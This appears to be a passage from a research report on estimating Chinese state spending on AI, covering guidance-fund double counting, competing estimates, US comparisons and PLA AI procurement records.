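| Ministry to national fund | Size of the national fund | 1 yuan |
| National fund to regional fund | Size of the regional fund | 2 yuan |
| Regional fund to smaller fund | Size of the smaller fund | 3 yuan |
| Smaller fund to start-up | Size of the start-up's funding round | 4 yuan |

The start-up has received one yuan. An analyst who adds up only the national and regional funds has already counted it twice.

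In June 2026 Wuhan launched its first city-level AI fund, worth 1 billion yuan. *一周产业基金｜北京百亿级国资基金落地；多地布局AI产业基金* (姚, 2026) lists a Hubei provincial fund for humanoid robots among the Wuhan fund's three backers, so part of the 1 billion yuan is also part of the provincial fund.

The national AI fund is a much larger case, because almost all of its money came from an existing state fund. *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation* (Ma and Tan, 2025) describes it as the joint creation of two ministries, which makes it sound like new money. But its registry entry, as reported in Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations*, lists its two partners as the third phase of the state's chip investment fund (the "Big Fund") and a management company. The Big Fund provided 60 billion of the AI fund's 60.06 billion yuan. The Star's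 *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025) gives the registered capital of the Big Fund's third phase as 344 billion yuan. Adding the two funds' headline figures gives 404 billion yuan, but the AI fund brought in only 60 million yuan that the Big Fund did not already have.

Matching money inflates the totals further. Beijing hopes its 100 billion yuan venture fund will attract nearly a trillion yuan of regional and private capital, and that trillion could be mistaken for government spending. *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund* (Song, 2026) reports that the city's 20 billion yuan AI fund is supposed to combine a "small investment" by the city with "large capital" from private investors.

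An analyst can avoid double counting by measuring state money at only one point. Counting it as it leaves government budgets misses whatever state companies add from their own earnings. Counting it as it reaches start-ups includes those additions, but the analyst then has to know how much of each investor's capital is public, and many funds mix public and private money.

### What foreign researchers can no longer open

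Registries, tender notices and academic papers used to fill some of these gaps. Much of that material has closed to foreigners since 2022.

| Source | When access changed | What foreign users lost |
|---|---|---|
| Wind, a financial data service | From 2022 | Detailed data on Chinese companies |
| Qichacha and Tianyancha, company databases | 2022–23 | Ownership and registration records |
| Procurement and patent databases | By May 2023 | Some or all overseas access, depending on the database |
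| CNKI, the main academic portal | 1 April 2023 | Theses, conference papers, census data and statistical yearbooks |

The date of the block on foreign access to CNKI comes from Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023), which reports that the portal holds more than 90% of the scholarly work published in China. The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* lists what went missing there. People outside China know about the procurement closures from a Wall Street Journal report that investingLive summarised. These closures may be the worst loss for a study of state spending, since tender documents can show what a public body bought and at what price.

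Researchers told The China Project that they had managed to continue their work despite the closures, and Chinese journalists still use the databases. Foreigners learned who had paid for the AI fund from a Global Times story that cited Qichacha, a registry they could no longer open themselves. The press covers a famous national fund, but it is unlikely to report a county's stake in a small robotics company.

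A researcher at Leiden University tried to load all 13,508 official Chinese government websites from 14 countries and found that more than half were inaccessible from abroad (Brussee 2026, *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*).

### Secrecy and ordinary bad statistics

Brussee found that only about 10% of the sites deliberately blocked foreign visitors. Another 40% or so failed mostly because of network bottlenecks and patchy infrastructure, so someone abroad who can't open a city's subsidy page has probably run into a technical fault, not a deliberate block. The deliberate blocking is concentrated in certain provinces and prefectures. Brussee attributes it to local officials reacting to pressure from above over cybersecurity, which in China includes stopping foreigners from piecing together public data.

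Brussee and von Carnap checked 3,863 links to official Chinese documents from 2021 and found that 22% no longer worked two years later. In most cases the whole site was unreachable or had been redesigned. Only 2% of the links led to a working site that no longer had the document.

There is evidence that the Chinese government deliberately withholds some policy documents. These documents carry serial numbers, so a gap in the sequence reveals an unpublished one. Using these gaps, Brussee and von Carnap found that the State Council released 88% of its documents in 2015 and 68% in 2022. The science ministry never released its five-year plan for science and innovation for 2021 to 2025. Disclosure rules also exempt Communist Party bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration, which co-founded the China Internet Investment Fund.

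Budgets usually divide money by department or type of work, and AI cuts across both, so the lack of an AI line is hardly secrecy. A hospital that buys a scanner with AI software, for example, records the purchase as a scanner. Inflated fund sizes are hardly secrecy either. Wang points out that local officials change posts every three to five years and want quick results, so they have good reason to announce large numbers. Secrecy leads outsiders to underestimate spending, while these announcements lead them to overestimate it by counting money that never arrived or that they have already counted.

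### What Washington publishes

The United States publishes more about its spending on civilian AI research. The South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* cites a September 2019 budget supplement that put planned federal spending on non-defence AI research at nearly $1 billion for fiscal 2020. Officials compiled the figure from across agencies and released it around the start of the fiscal year. China has published no equivalent figure.

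The American figure also has limits. Acharya and Arnold warn that even US budget documents rarely have enough detail to pick out AI research. In their example, one budget line for a surveillance system that uses AI may cover development, hardware, communications equipment and staff. The federal research figure also leaves out the tax breaks that American states give data centres, which a fair comparison with Chinese local subsidies would include. The US government also withholds details of its classified programmes, publishing overall totals for its intelligence budget but not the amount that goes to AI.

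### What can be traced for named developers

Because a national total can't be established, some investigators examine individual companies. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China used corporate filings to argue that DeepSeek had "significant" ties to the Chinese government through state-linked hardware distributors and a research institute, Zhejiang Lab (Claims Journal, 2025). Such ties may matter for security, but they don't show that the state paid DeepSeek anything.

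In a joint report in November 2026, the chairmen of the same committee and the House Homeland Security Committee wrote that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with support from "state investment funds, state-owned shareholders, and subsidized compute". The report has a short public annex on state support and a classified annex. The chairmen want American businesses to rely less on Chinese models, so their claims need as much checking as a Chinese ministry's.

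Chinese disclosures confirm that state money reaches AI companies through investment funds, though the known sums are modest. According to Caixin, the national AI fund put about 980 million yuan into DeepSeek's first funding round, which valued the company at 350 billion yuan. That works out to a stake of about 0.28%. Based on the total reported by The Information, the fund supplied less than 2% of the round, though other investors in it may also have had state funding. The fund also paid 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14% of Kling AI, Kuaishou's video-model business. That price is public because Kuaishou is listed in Hong Kong and announced the deal to the exchange.

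Moonshot is harder to judge because the amount the fund invested has not been made public. Caixin reports only that the fund took part in a round valuing the company at $35 billion. According to the Sina article, the fund led that round, which raised more than $3.5 billion. Lead investors tend to put in one of the larger amounts, so this may well be the fund's largest stake in a model developer.

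The registries also list state shareholders. The speech and language-model company iFlytek has at least two, the national AI fund, with 0.80%, and China Mobile's fund. Unitree's backers have included the China Internet Investment Fund and public investment vehicles from Shenzhen, Beijing and Shanghai, alongside Tencent and Alibaba. A stake as small as the AI fund's in iFlytek gives the state little of the profit, though other investors may take it as a sign that Beijing approves.

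Subsidised compute is the hardest of the three to check, and it could be worth more than a small shareholding to a developer short of chips. If a city pays part of a laboratory's computing bill, no shares change hands, so nothing appears in the registry. Accounting rules require listed companies, such as Zhipu and MiniMax, to disclose government grants, so their accounts are the best place to look. DeepSeek is private and has no duty to publish accounts.

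## Estimates of Chinese government AI spending

China publishes no total for its government AI spending, and outside estimates of annual spending range from $138 million to $56 billion, mostly because they cover different things. For example, one covers research grants in 2018, while another covers data centres and power equipment in 2025.

### A few billion dollars in 2018

In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, said that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. Her method isn't public, and she didn't say the money was for research or came from the state. Commentators nevertheless compared her $70 billion figure with the Pentagon's research budget. Acharya and Arnold, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), published a more careful estimate in December 2019.

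One estimate of Chinese government spending on AI research and development in 2018 covers both central and local authorities. It is based on the 436.7 billion yuan that the Ministry of Finance reported for basic research, applied research and technical development. AI's share of that money was estimated from project descriptions in the two grant programmes that publish them.

The estimate for basic research is based on grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, 1% to 3% of which went to AI. Applying that share to the 64.9 billion yuan spent on basic research gives 0.65 to 2 billion yuan. The estimate for everything else is based on the National Key R&D Programmes, where AI's share was 3% by a strict standard and 13% by a generous one. It lowers the top of that range to 10% because much of the extra money would go on hardware for robots and "smart" infrastructure. Applying 3% to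 10% to the remaining 371.8 billion yuan gives 11 to 37 billion. The total is 11.7 to 39 billion yuan, or $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion.

About 95% of the total therefore depends on the second share, the weaker of the two. Acharya and Arnold derived it from calls for proposals worth 13.6 billion yuan and applied it to a pool of money 27 times as large. The calls date from October 2018 to August 2019, so most describe plans for the following year. Acharya and Arnold rated their certainty about this part as low and asked readers to treat the numbers as only a rough order of magnitude.

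They had low to moderate confidence that China's government spent a few billion dollars on AI R&D in 2018, and were more confident that it did not spend tens of billions. The second claim is fairly safe, because civilian spending would have reached $20 billion only if AI had received almost a third of all the R&D money in the accounts. Adding their guess at military research raises the top of the range to only $8.4 billion.

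Acharya and Arnold excluded guidance funds from the total because a company that sells shares to a state fund can spend the money on salaries, advertising or offices. They considered such a stake equivalent to an ordinary venture capital investment. Counting it for China would require counting private venture capital for the United States too, and they expected that comparison to favour the United States.

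Acharya and Arnold estimated the funds' AI spending separately. They found 48 funds that might plausibly invest in AI, with combined targets of $628 billion, and assumed that these had raised a third of that, or $209 billion. If the funds invested a fifth of their capital each year, as the state's chip fund did, they would have spent about $40 billion in 2018. Acharya and Arnold assumed that AI's share of this spending was about twice its share of spending in the research programmes, which gives $2 billion to $8 billion for AI. They thought the true figure was probably lower.

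### A floor of $138 million

Two months later, *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gave a much smaller number. The paper came from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. Its aim was narrower than CSET's, as it estimated how much Chinese spending in 2018 could fairly be compared with the US government's official figure for civilian AI research. It counted only central government money that went mainly to AI, paid for R&D, and was likely to reach its recipients.

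They also used the US government's definition of AI, which is strict. US budget officials sort computing research into eleven categories, and a project counts as AI only if it doesn't belong mainly in one of the other ten, such as robotics or large-scale data management. A keyword search of the National Key R&D Programmes found 61 projects. After reading the descriptions, Colvin and colleagues classed only 11 as AI, worth 162 million yuan ($24 million). They put another 33, worth 610 million yuan, in the neighbouring categories. Some of the rest mentioned artificial intelligence but had little or nothing to do with it.

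The Natural Science Foundation's grants under five subject codes, such as machine learning and natural language processing, added $32 million. The largest part, $82 million, came from an AI "megaproject", one of the state's long-term research drives. It had a budget of 870 million yuan for 16 research tasks. Ten of the tasks met the definition, and Colvin and colleagues assumed that all 16 would get equal funding.

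The three parts add up to $138 million, which Colvin and colleagues call a lower bound. It leaves out local government spending, regular funding for state research institutes, tax breaks, and the matching money that many grant winners must provide. The foundation and the key programmes together handled only about 10% of the roughly $60 billion that Chinese governments spent on civilian R&D in 2018. Colvin and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could examine the other 90% as closely.

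The megaproject figure may be too high for a single year, because the budget is assumed to cover the projects' whole life, and such projects last three to five years. So $138 million is a floor for what these programmes had committed, but not necessarily for what they paid out in 2018.

They considered only the foundation's grants fully comparable with American spending, and concluded that nobody could make a credible national estimate from public data. One of their reasons, which counts against CSET's method, was that both teams had studied programmes where they already knew there was AI research, so applying the same share to the whole R&D budget could overstate the total. This objection is fair, but a floor this low is little help in estimating the actual amount. CSET's range is more useful for judging the scale of the effort, as long as nobody treats its ends as precise.

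### $184 billion from guidance funds

The most widely repeated figure of recent years, $184 billion, is much larger. It is an estimate of how much guidance funds invested in AI firms from 2000 to 2023, and it comes from *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, by the economists Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024). Stanford HAI cites it in the AI Index.

The economists combined two commercial databases of investment deals with company registrations from Tianyancha and identified 1,863 government funds. About 73% of these funds' money went into other funds first. They followed the money through up to four layers of ownership and linked more than 90% of it to companies that make products or provide services. This method is much better than adding up the sizes of funds, which counts the same money twice when one fund invests in another.

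The study identified AI firms by searching the business descriptions in 80 million registration records for keywords. The keywords included "machine learning" and "computer vision", but also "big data", "robotics" and "automation". About 1.4 million firms matched, or one in 57 on the register. Government funds had invested in 9,623 of them, through more than 20,000 transactions totaling $184 billion.

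A keyword in a registration doesn't show how much AI a company does. A maker of factory equipment that lists "automation" would count as an AI firm, and all the state money it received would count as AI funding. Other data suggest that the definition is very broad. Quid, the data company that supplies the AI Index's investment figures, counts 1,766 newly funded AI companies in China from 2013 to 2025, less than a fifth of the number that Beraja and colleagues found had received government money. Colvin and colleagues, using other commercial data, put all venture investment in Chinese AI firms at about $6 billion in 2018 and treated that as the most that guidance funds could have contributed. If most of the $184 billion arrived in the decade to 2023, the average would be about $18 billion a year, three times the 2018 figure.

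The definition might also miss some relevant money, because the listed keywords don't include semiconductors. Wang gives the three rounds of the state's chip fund as 138.7 billion, 204 billion and 344 billion yuan. Companies that received this money would count only if their registrations mentioned one of the AI terms.

Beraja and colleagues say that AI firms received 23% of everything the funds invested, but they describe the $912 billion total in two ways. In one passage the funds "invested" it, and in another it is their "total capital", which would include unspent money. The figure looks more like capital than spending, because it is close to the 6.44 trillion yuan (roughly $900 billion) that Wang reports as guidance funds' commitments at the end of 2024. Also, 23% of $912 billion would be about $210 billion, not $184 billion. Perhaps the percentage applies only to the money the economists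 could trace. They give no margin of error for either total.

Some details have changed as others repeated the figure. A policy brief from SCCEI says the AI money went to "1.4 million AI-related firms", but that is the number of firms that matched the keywords. The $184 billion went to 9,623 firms, an average of about $19 million each. Divided among 1.4 million firms, it would average about $130,000 each.

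Little of this money seems to have gone towards building the best model. Government funds are spread more evenly across the country than private ones, and local funds matter most in the poorer provinces. Government funds also picked weaker companies. When they received investment, privately backed firms had produced, on average, three times as much software as government-backed firms. The government-backed firms then increased their output by around 500%, growing faster than the privately backed firms, though from a lower base. Among firms that attracted both kinds of money, the state had invested first in 71% of cases, which suggests that its choices encouraged private investors. Beraja and colleagues say it will take more evidence to show whether the returns justify the cost.

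### Bank of America's projection for 2025

The $56 billion figure comes from a June 2025 Bank of America report. It became public mainly through a South China Morning Post interview with Matty Zhao, who helps lead the bank's research on Chinese shares. Fintech News Hong Kong reported that the bank projected China's capital spending on AI in 2025 at 600 to 700 billion yuan ($84 to 98 billion), up to 48% more than in 2024.

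According to Tech Wire Asia (2025), the bank expected up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) to come from government and 172 billion ($24 billion) from the big internet companies. The rest would come from telecoms operators and special-purpose bonds, which local governments issue to pay for construction projects. Counting the bonds and the state-controlled telecoms operators as public money could therefore put the state's share at more than 70% of the total.

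Capital spending is spending on long-lasting assets, here mostly data centres, their equipment and their power supply. It includes very little of the research spending that CSET and IDA were trying to measure, since it excludes costs such as researchers' salaries. The figure was also a mid-year forecast, with the public part given only as a maximum. Tech Wire Asia gives neither the bank's method nor a margin of error.

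The figure for the internet companies looks too low. Silicon UK's *ByteDance Capex Dwarfs Chinese Rivals In AI Spending Boom* reported that ByteDance alone was expected to make 160 billion yuan of capital investments in 2025, which would leave 12 billion for all the others. Alibaba's plan averages nearly 130 billion a year. China Banking News cites a team led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University, which expected the big technology companies and the three telecoms operators to invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025. If government spending reached the full 400 billion, the bank's projection would leave at most 300 billion for those companies and the special-purpose bonds combined.

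Some of the difference may be spending on things other than AI or on data centres outside mainland China. But if the bank underestimated what companies spent, either its total was too low or it credited the government with some of the companies' spending. It is safer to treat the $56 billion, which comes from one bank, as a ceiling for public money of all kinds than as a measurement of what the government paid.

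### The $295 billion data-centre plan

Bloomberg first reported the largest headline figure of 2026 on 9 June, in *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*. Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, it said government agencies were drafting a plan to spend around 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres, and domestic suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including the AI chips. Reuters carried the figure the same day but credited Bloomberg, so its story is not independent confirmation.

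Spread evenly, the plan comes to about $59 billion a year. When Bloomberg described it, the plan was still in early discussions and not yet a budget. Its details could change, and neither the planning agency nor the finance ministry had answered requests for comment. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds, and the rest from bank loans and private capital, so not all of the 2 trillion yuan would be government money. Including the power grid could raise the total to at least 5 trillion yuan, which readers could mistake for AI spending.

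The sum may not be new either. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that three government bodies issued guidelines for data infrastructure in January 2025. Officials said then that the work would lead to about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. That forecast covered investment from every source, whereas Bloomberg described a mostly state-financed plan that excluded spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent. The two figures could describe versions of one programme or different programmes that happen to have the same total. Adding them together would be a mistake until somebody shows that they are separate.

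The plan may also overlap with other totals. Rhodium Group's projection of infrastructure spending for 2026 already includes China Mobile's data centres, and analysts may already count some of the state funds that would help pay for the plan.

### Why one figure is 400 times another

Bank of America's estimate of $56 billion is 406 times IDA's $138 million. That ratio can be roughly split into differences of method, scope and year, because Colvin and colleagues also used CSET's approach to estimate spending on the same programmes and got $211 million to $452 million.

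| Change | Figure after the change | Multiplied by | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with IDA's count for 2018 | $138 million | – | – |
| Use CSET's looser definition of AI | $211–452 million | 1.5–3.3 | Method |
| Extend the count to all civilian government R&D | $1.7–5.7 billion | 8–13 | Scope |
| Move to 2025, in line with the whole science budget | $2.5–8.5 billion | 1.5 | Year |
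| Replace research with data centres, chips and power | $56 billion | 7–22 | Scope |

The two differences in scope together explain a factor of roughly 80 to 180 in the gap between the two studies' estimates. The disagreement about which projects count as AI, which takes up much of both studies, explains a factor of about three at most.

The figure for the change of year is the least certain. China's science and technology spending rose from 832.7 billion yuan in 2018 to a budgeted 1.24 trillion in 2025, a factor of about 1.5. The table's figure is calculated as if AI's share of that money stayed the same, which is unlikely after ChatGPT and DeepSeek. If the share tripled, the change of year would account for a factor of 4.5, and the figure in the last row would fall to between 2 and 7. The extension to all civilian R&D also partly reflects a difference in method, because it relies on CSET's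 assumption that two programmes represent the rest. The example also compares a lower bound with an upper bound, which makes the ratio larger than the real disagreement.

The best estimate of Beijing's AI spending depends on the type of spending. For research, CSET's few billion dollars is the better starting point, with an allowance for growth since 2018. The tens of billions a year in the bank's projection and Bloomberg's report are more useful for data-centre construction, though the first is a forecast and the second is based on a draft.

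### What the US government spends

The US government planned to spend $654.4 million in fiscal 2020 on civilian research in the AI category that IDA borrowed, and another $319.1 million on AI work within neighbouring categories. IDA's estimate of $138 million for China should therefore be compared with the $654.4 million, and CSET's estimate of $1.7 to 5.7 billion with the US total of about $970 million. Both comparisons are rough because IDA examined only part of China's research system, and CSET included Chinese local governments while the US total covers only federal money.

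Acharya and Arnold concluded that China probably wasn't dramatically outspending the US government on AI research. The top of their range is nearly six times US government spending, but it relies on the broadest assumptions. The two countries' grants also cover different costs. A grant from China's Natural Science Foundation can't cover any of a senior researcher's salary, as Colvin and colleagues note, whereas one from the US National Science Foundation can cover up to two months a year. Some of the cost of Chinese research is therefore in other budgets.

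More recent figures mix research with purchases. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in US federal contracts and grants related to AI from 2013 to 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year. Beraja and colleagues report that Chinese government bodies buy about $5.6 billion of AI a year, and that the Biden administration put around $6 billion into AI-related research projects in its first two years. These figures use different definitions, so the ratios between them aren't very informative. They are at least consistent with the view that China's government spends more. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, an early 2025 report by the security company Recorded Future, judged that China's government-led funding "likely exceeds" what American federal and state governments provide. That seems right, especially if guidance funds are counted.

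### Private investment and capital spending

Including private spending changes the comparison considerably, because large American technology companies are expected to invest far more than their Chinese counterparts. Bloomberg puts 2026 capital spending at $725 billion for American technology leaders, and Trivium China puts it at $760 billion for the biggest cloud companies. Goldman Sachs expected China's top internet firms to invest more than $70 billion. The other figures in the table are from Stanford HAI.

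| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| Private investment in generative AI, 2025 | $163.6 billion | $1.5 billion | 111 |
| Private investment in AI, 2013–25 | $757.3 billion | $131.8 billion | 5.7 |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 1,953 | 161 | 12 |
| Large technology companies' capital spending, 2026 | $725 billion | More than $70 billion | About 10 |

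The ratio of 23 between American and Chinese private investment is unusually high compared with the longer record. American investment rose 160% in 2025 and Chinese investment 32%, and a few enormous deals had a large effect. OpenAI's $40 billion round was more than three times China's total for the year. The ratio could fall just as quickly, since the 2026 rounds by DeepSeek and Moonshot come to more than $15 billion, already above China's total for 2025.

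Private investment in this table means financing, such as venture capital, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. Stock market listings and takeovers are counted separately. The measure also excludes what companies spend from their own profits, such as Alibaba's or Microsoft's purchases of chips for their cloud businesses. This spending pays for much of the computing in both countries. Capital spending is therefore a better guide to the resources behind each country's models, but it is an imperfect one. American companies build some of their data centres abroad, and Bloomberg notes that construction, labour and components cost less in China, so a dollar buys more there.

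### Adding the state's money

Comparing only private investment understates China's spending on AI, because guidance funds and state telecoms companies make some of the investments that private investors make in America. Some government support also never passes through a budget. RAND, the American research organisation, describes a shift from direct spending towards guidance funds, targeted credit, tax incentives and purchasing mandates, which spreads the cost of industrial policy across firms and institutions. If Beijing tells a state company to buy Chinese chips, for instance, the company bears any extra cost and the finance ministry records no spending.

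The $184 billion from guidance funds covers more than two decades, so it would be misleading to add all of it to China's $12.4 billion in private investment and compare the total with one year of American investment. That total, $196 billion, would be more than two thirds of the American level. Even if nearly all the state money arrived in the last decade of the period, the average is about $18 billion a year. Adding that average to the private figure gives around $30 billion, which reduces the American lead from 23 times to about nine. The funds' AI investment was growing, so the amount for 2025 may well be higher than the average, but it would have to be around ten times the average to justify adding the whole sum.

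A comparison over the whole period avoids that mistake. Adding the $184 billion to China's $131.8 billion of private investment since 2013 gives about $316 billion. The United States figure is $757 billion, 2.4 times as much. This comparison is probably too favourable to China, because the $184 billion covers many firms that Quid wouldn't class as AI companies and goes back to 2000. Some of it may also be counted already in the private figure, because state and private funds often invest in the same company. Of the 9,623 firms with government money, 4,115 also had private investors, and a database that records the full value of a funding round would include the state's contribution.

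Capital spending is simpler to add up, because Bloomberg's sources said that the 2 trillion yuan plan excludes private firms. One year of that plan, at $59 billion, plus the $70 billion that Goldman Sachs expected from the internet companies is about $130 billion, or 18% of the American figure for 2026. Rhodium Group's projection for the same year, which covers both state and private companies, is 932 billion yuan (about $139 billion), or 19%. Both are forecasts, and the first assumes that a draft plan goes ahead in full. Still, they suggest that China has been keeping close to American models with perhaps a fifth of the infrastructure investment. This American lead is much smaller than 23 to one, but hidden state spending would have to be several times the published estimates to close it.

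## Military AI: budgets, procurement notices and official assessments

If the Chinese state is hiding large sums for AI, the armed forces are the most likely place. The government announces a single defence total each March, which for 2024 was 1.67 trillion yuan (about $231 billion). Its 2019 defence white paper split the 2017 budget into three categories: personnel, training and upkeep, and equipment, with equipment taking 41%. A drone with AI guidance counts as equipment, and the engineer who maintains its software probably counts as personnel, so even complete accounts in this format would not show a figure for AI.

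Outside estimates of total defence spending are much higher, because the announced budget leaves out the paramilitary police, some military research and some purchases of foreign weapons. The Pentagon estimated that China spent 40% to 90% more than it announced for 2024, or $330 billion to $450 billion. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which compiles military budgets worldwide, estimated $314 billion. Analysts reach these totals by adding the missing categories, none of which is AI. The $120 billion between the Pentagon's low and high figures is twice Bank of America's upper estimate for all public AI spending in 2025, so these totals could miss a large military AI programme, though that isn't evidence that one exists. Acharya and Arnold guessed that military AI research came to at most about $2.7 billion in 2018.

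There is no public Chinese figure for military AI spending. The United States publishes more, but its figures depend on the definition used. The Pentagon asked Congress for $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2025 and $13.4 billion for "autonomy and autonomous systems" in fiscal 2026. The sevenfold difference does not measure growth in military AI spending, because the later request covers whole drones and unmanned boats as well as software. Both figures are requests, and neither shows how much AI there is in classified programmes.

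### Adding up procurement notices

Since the budget is no help, researchers look at what the PLA buys. The PLA advertises some of its needs publicly and later posts award notices that name the winning supplier and usually give the price. Researchers collect these documents, use keyword searches and language models to find the ones about AI, check a sample by hand, and add up the prices.

CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, published in October 2021, was an early study of this kind. It used 343 notices of AI contracts that the PLA and state-owned defence companies awarded between April and November 2020, according to CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, which surprised people who thought large state firms made China's arms.

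McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, repeated the exercise for CSET with a much larger sample. They found 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024, won by 1,560 organisations. The 2,090 notices that listed a price totalled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each on average. They then looked closely at the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts.

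| Type of supplier | Total of priced contracts | Average priced contract | Contracts with no price |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 21% |
| Firms that report no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 22% |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 36% |

The newer study partly confirms the older one. Firms that report no state ownership made up 72% of the 338 and won more contracts than either of the other groups, but the state companies won more than twice as much money. The two suppliers with the most contracts were the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose institutes won 92, and CETC, a state electronics group, which won 90. So the PLA buys from a wide range of companies, but its larger AI contracts still tend to go to its traditional suppliers.

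The label "no state ownership" is also fairly loose, because it relies on what companies write on their own websites. The most successful firm in that group, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts. It was formerly a subsidiary of iFlytek, the speech company in which the national AI fund has a small stake. iFlytek reportedly sold it in 2021, but the ultimate owners after the sale included iFlytek executives.

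The number of notices from May to December rose by 20% between the two years, from 1,039 to 1,249, and their value rose by 12.5%. McFaul and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA significantly expanded its AI purchases. They may be right, but officers could also have published more of their contracts, or suppliers could have described more of their products as AI.

About 27% of the notices have no price. If those contracts were as large on average as the priced ones, the two-year total would be around $730 million. Secret contracts are a bigger problem than missing prices, because the study excludes classified documents and nobody outside the PLA knows what share of its AI purchases is secret. McFaul and colleagues add that a company that does well on public contracts can gain access to contracts the PLA awards by invitation or without competition. If so, the most sensitive work is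 probably missing from the data.

The $535.5 million is therefore a minimum. Spread over two years, it is a little more than 0.1% of the announced defence budget, far too low to be a believable estimate of AI spending by a military preparing for "intelligentised" warfare. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a contract with Anthropic alone worth up to $200 million, more than a third of the PLA's two-year published total, although this comparison mostly reflects what each side publishes.

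### What a notice proves

The PLA's requests to suppliers are more informative about its intentions than its contract awards are. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. The PLA asked for software to find ships and submarines, to recognise people by their faces and gait, and to make and detect deepfakes. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Many others were for decision-support systems, which sort incoming information and suggest actions to commanders.

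These requests are good evidence of what the PLA wants and what worries it. The researchers found a particular emphasis on countering American strengths at sea and in space. They also note that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, so a long list of requests can reflect weaknesses as well as ambition.

Procurement requests are much weaker evidence of what the PLA has than of what it wants. Most had fairly small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. There were over three times as many requests as award notices. Some projects may have been cancelled and others may have gone ahead without a published award, but the two CSET studies can't show which.

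A contract award shows that a buyer agreed to pay for something. Harbin Engineering University, for example, won a contract to develop a model for reassigning tasks within a swarm of underwater drones. The notice doesn't show whether the model worked, whether the swarm exists or whether any naval unit uses it. An analyst would need other evidence to establish that, such as footage of exercises, test results or intercepted communications, and most test results and intercepts are secret.

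Records of chip purchases need the same careful interpretation. Reuters found that Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which researches military aircraft and missiles, bought two Nvidia H200 chips in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, 2026). The university has been on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's trade blacklist, since 2001. It also won 33 AI contracts from the PLA, the most of any defence university in the CSET data.

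The purchase record shows that the two chips were for the university's management school. Its cybersecurity school rented servers with 16 H200s for seven months to refine AI models, and another institute bought time on at least 24 older A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow, which is useful in designing aircraft. These contracts show that a blacklisted institution can obtain restricted chips through little-known domestic suppliers. But a few dozen chips are far too few to train a frontier model, and the records don't connect any of them to a weapon.

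Such claims will be harder for outsiders to check in future. Probasco and colleagues write that the requests they studied are no longer online, and they don't cite individual documents because the material is sensitive. Many procurement databases have also closed to foreign users, so other researchers mostly have to trust CSET's reading.

### American official assessments

US agencies can draw on intelligence that CSET can't, though their public reports usually give the conclusions and leave out the evidence.

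The Pentagon published its latest annual report on Chinese military power in December 2025. According to DefenseScoop (2025), it describes continued Chinese investment during 2024 in AI for drones, intelligence, decision-making, cyber operations and information campaigns, which closely matches CSET's list. The Pentagon also judged, in a passage quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*, that China is still developing the concepts and capabilities it would need for intelligentised warfare. So even the Pentagon, which has good reason to take the threat seriously, didn't claim that the PLA had already reached its goal. The report's account of Chinese investment is from 2024, however, and AI changes quickly, so it may be out of date.

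In their annual threat assessment, released on 18 March 2026, US intelligence agencies called China "the most capable competitor in this field" and said it aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030, as quoted by The Cipher Brief. That description still places China second, and the 2030 date reflects Beijing's goal rather than its current capability.

The third body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, made the strongest claims about chips. In its November 2026 report, it accused China of trying to evade export controls to obtain the semiconductors behind its "intelligentization drive". *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) also quotes the commission as calling the gap in compute "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls". The commission considers chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another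 Chinese designer, still inferior to Nvidia's. Some of the evidence comes from procurement records reported by the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk (2026), which show units linked to the PLA repeatedly seeking Nvidia's A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips between 2019 and 2025 for purposes including cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development.

This is decent evidence that the PLA prefers Nvidia's chips to Chinese ones, but it doesn't show how many the PLA obtained. Nvidia maintains that export controls have effectively shut it out of China's market for AI data centres, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). Even if that is true of Nvidia's own sales, it doesn't cover chips that reach Chinese buyers through smugglers or resellers.

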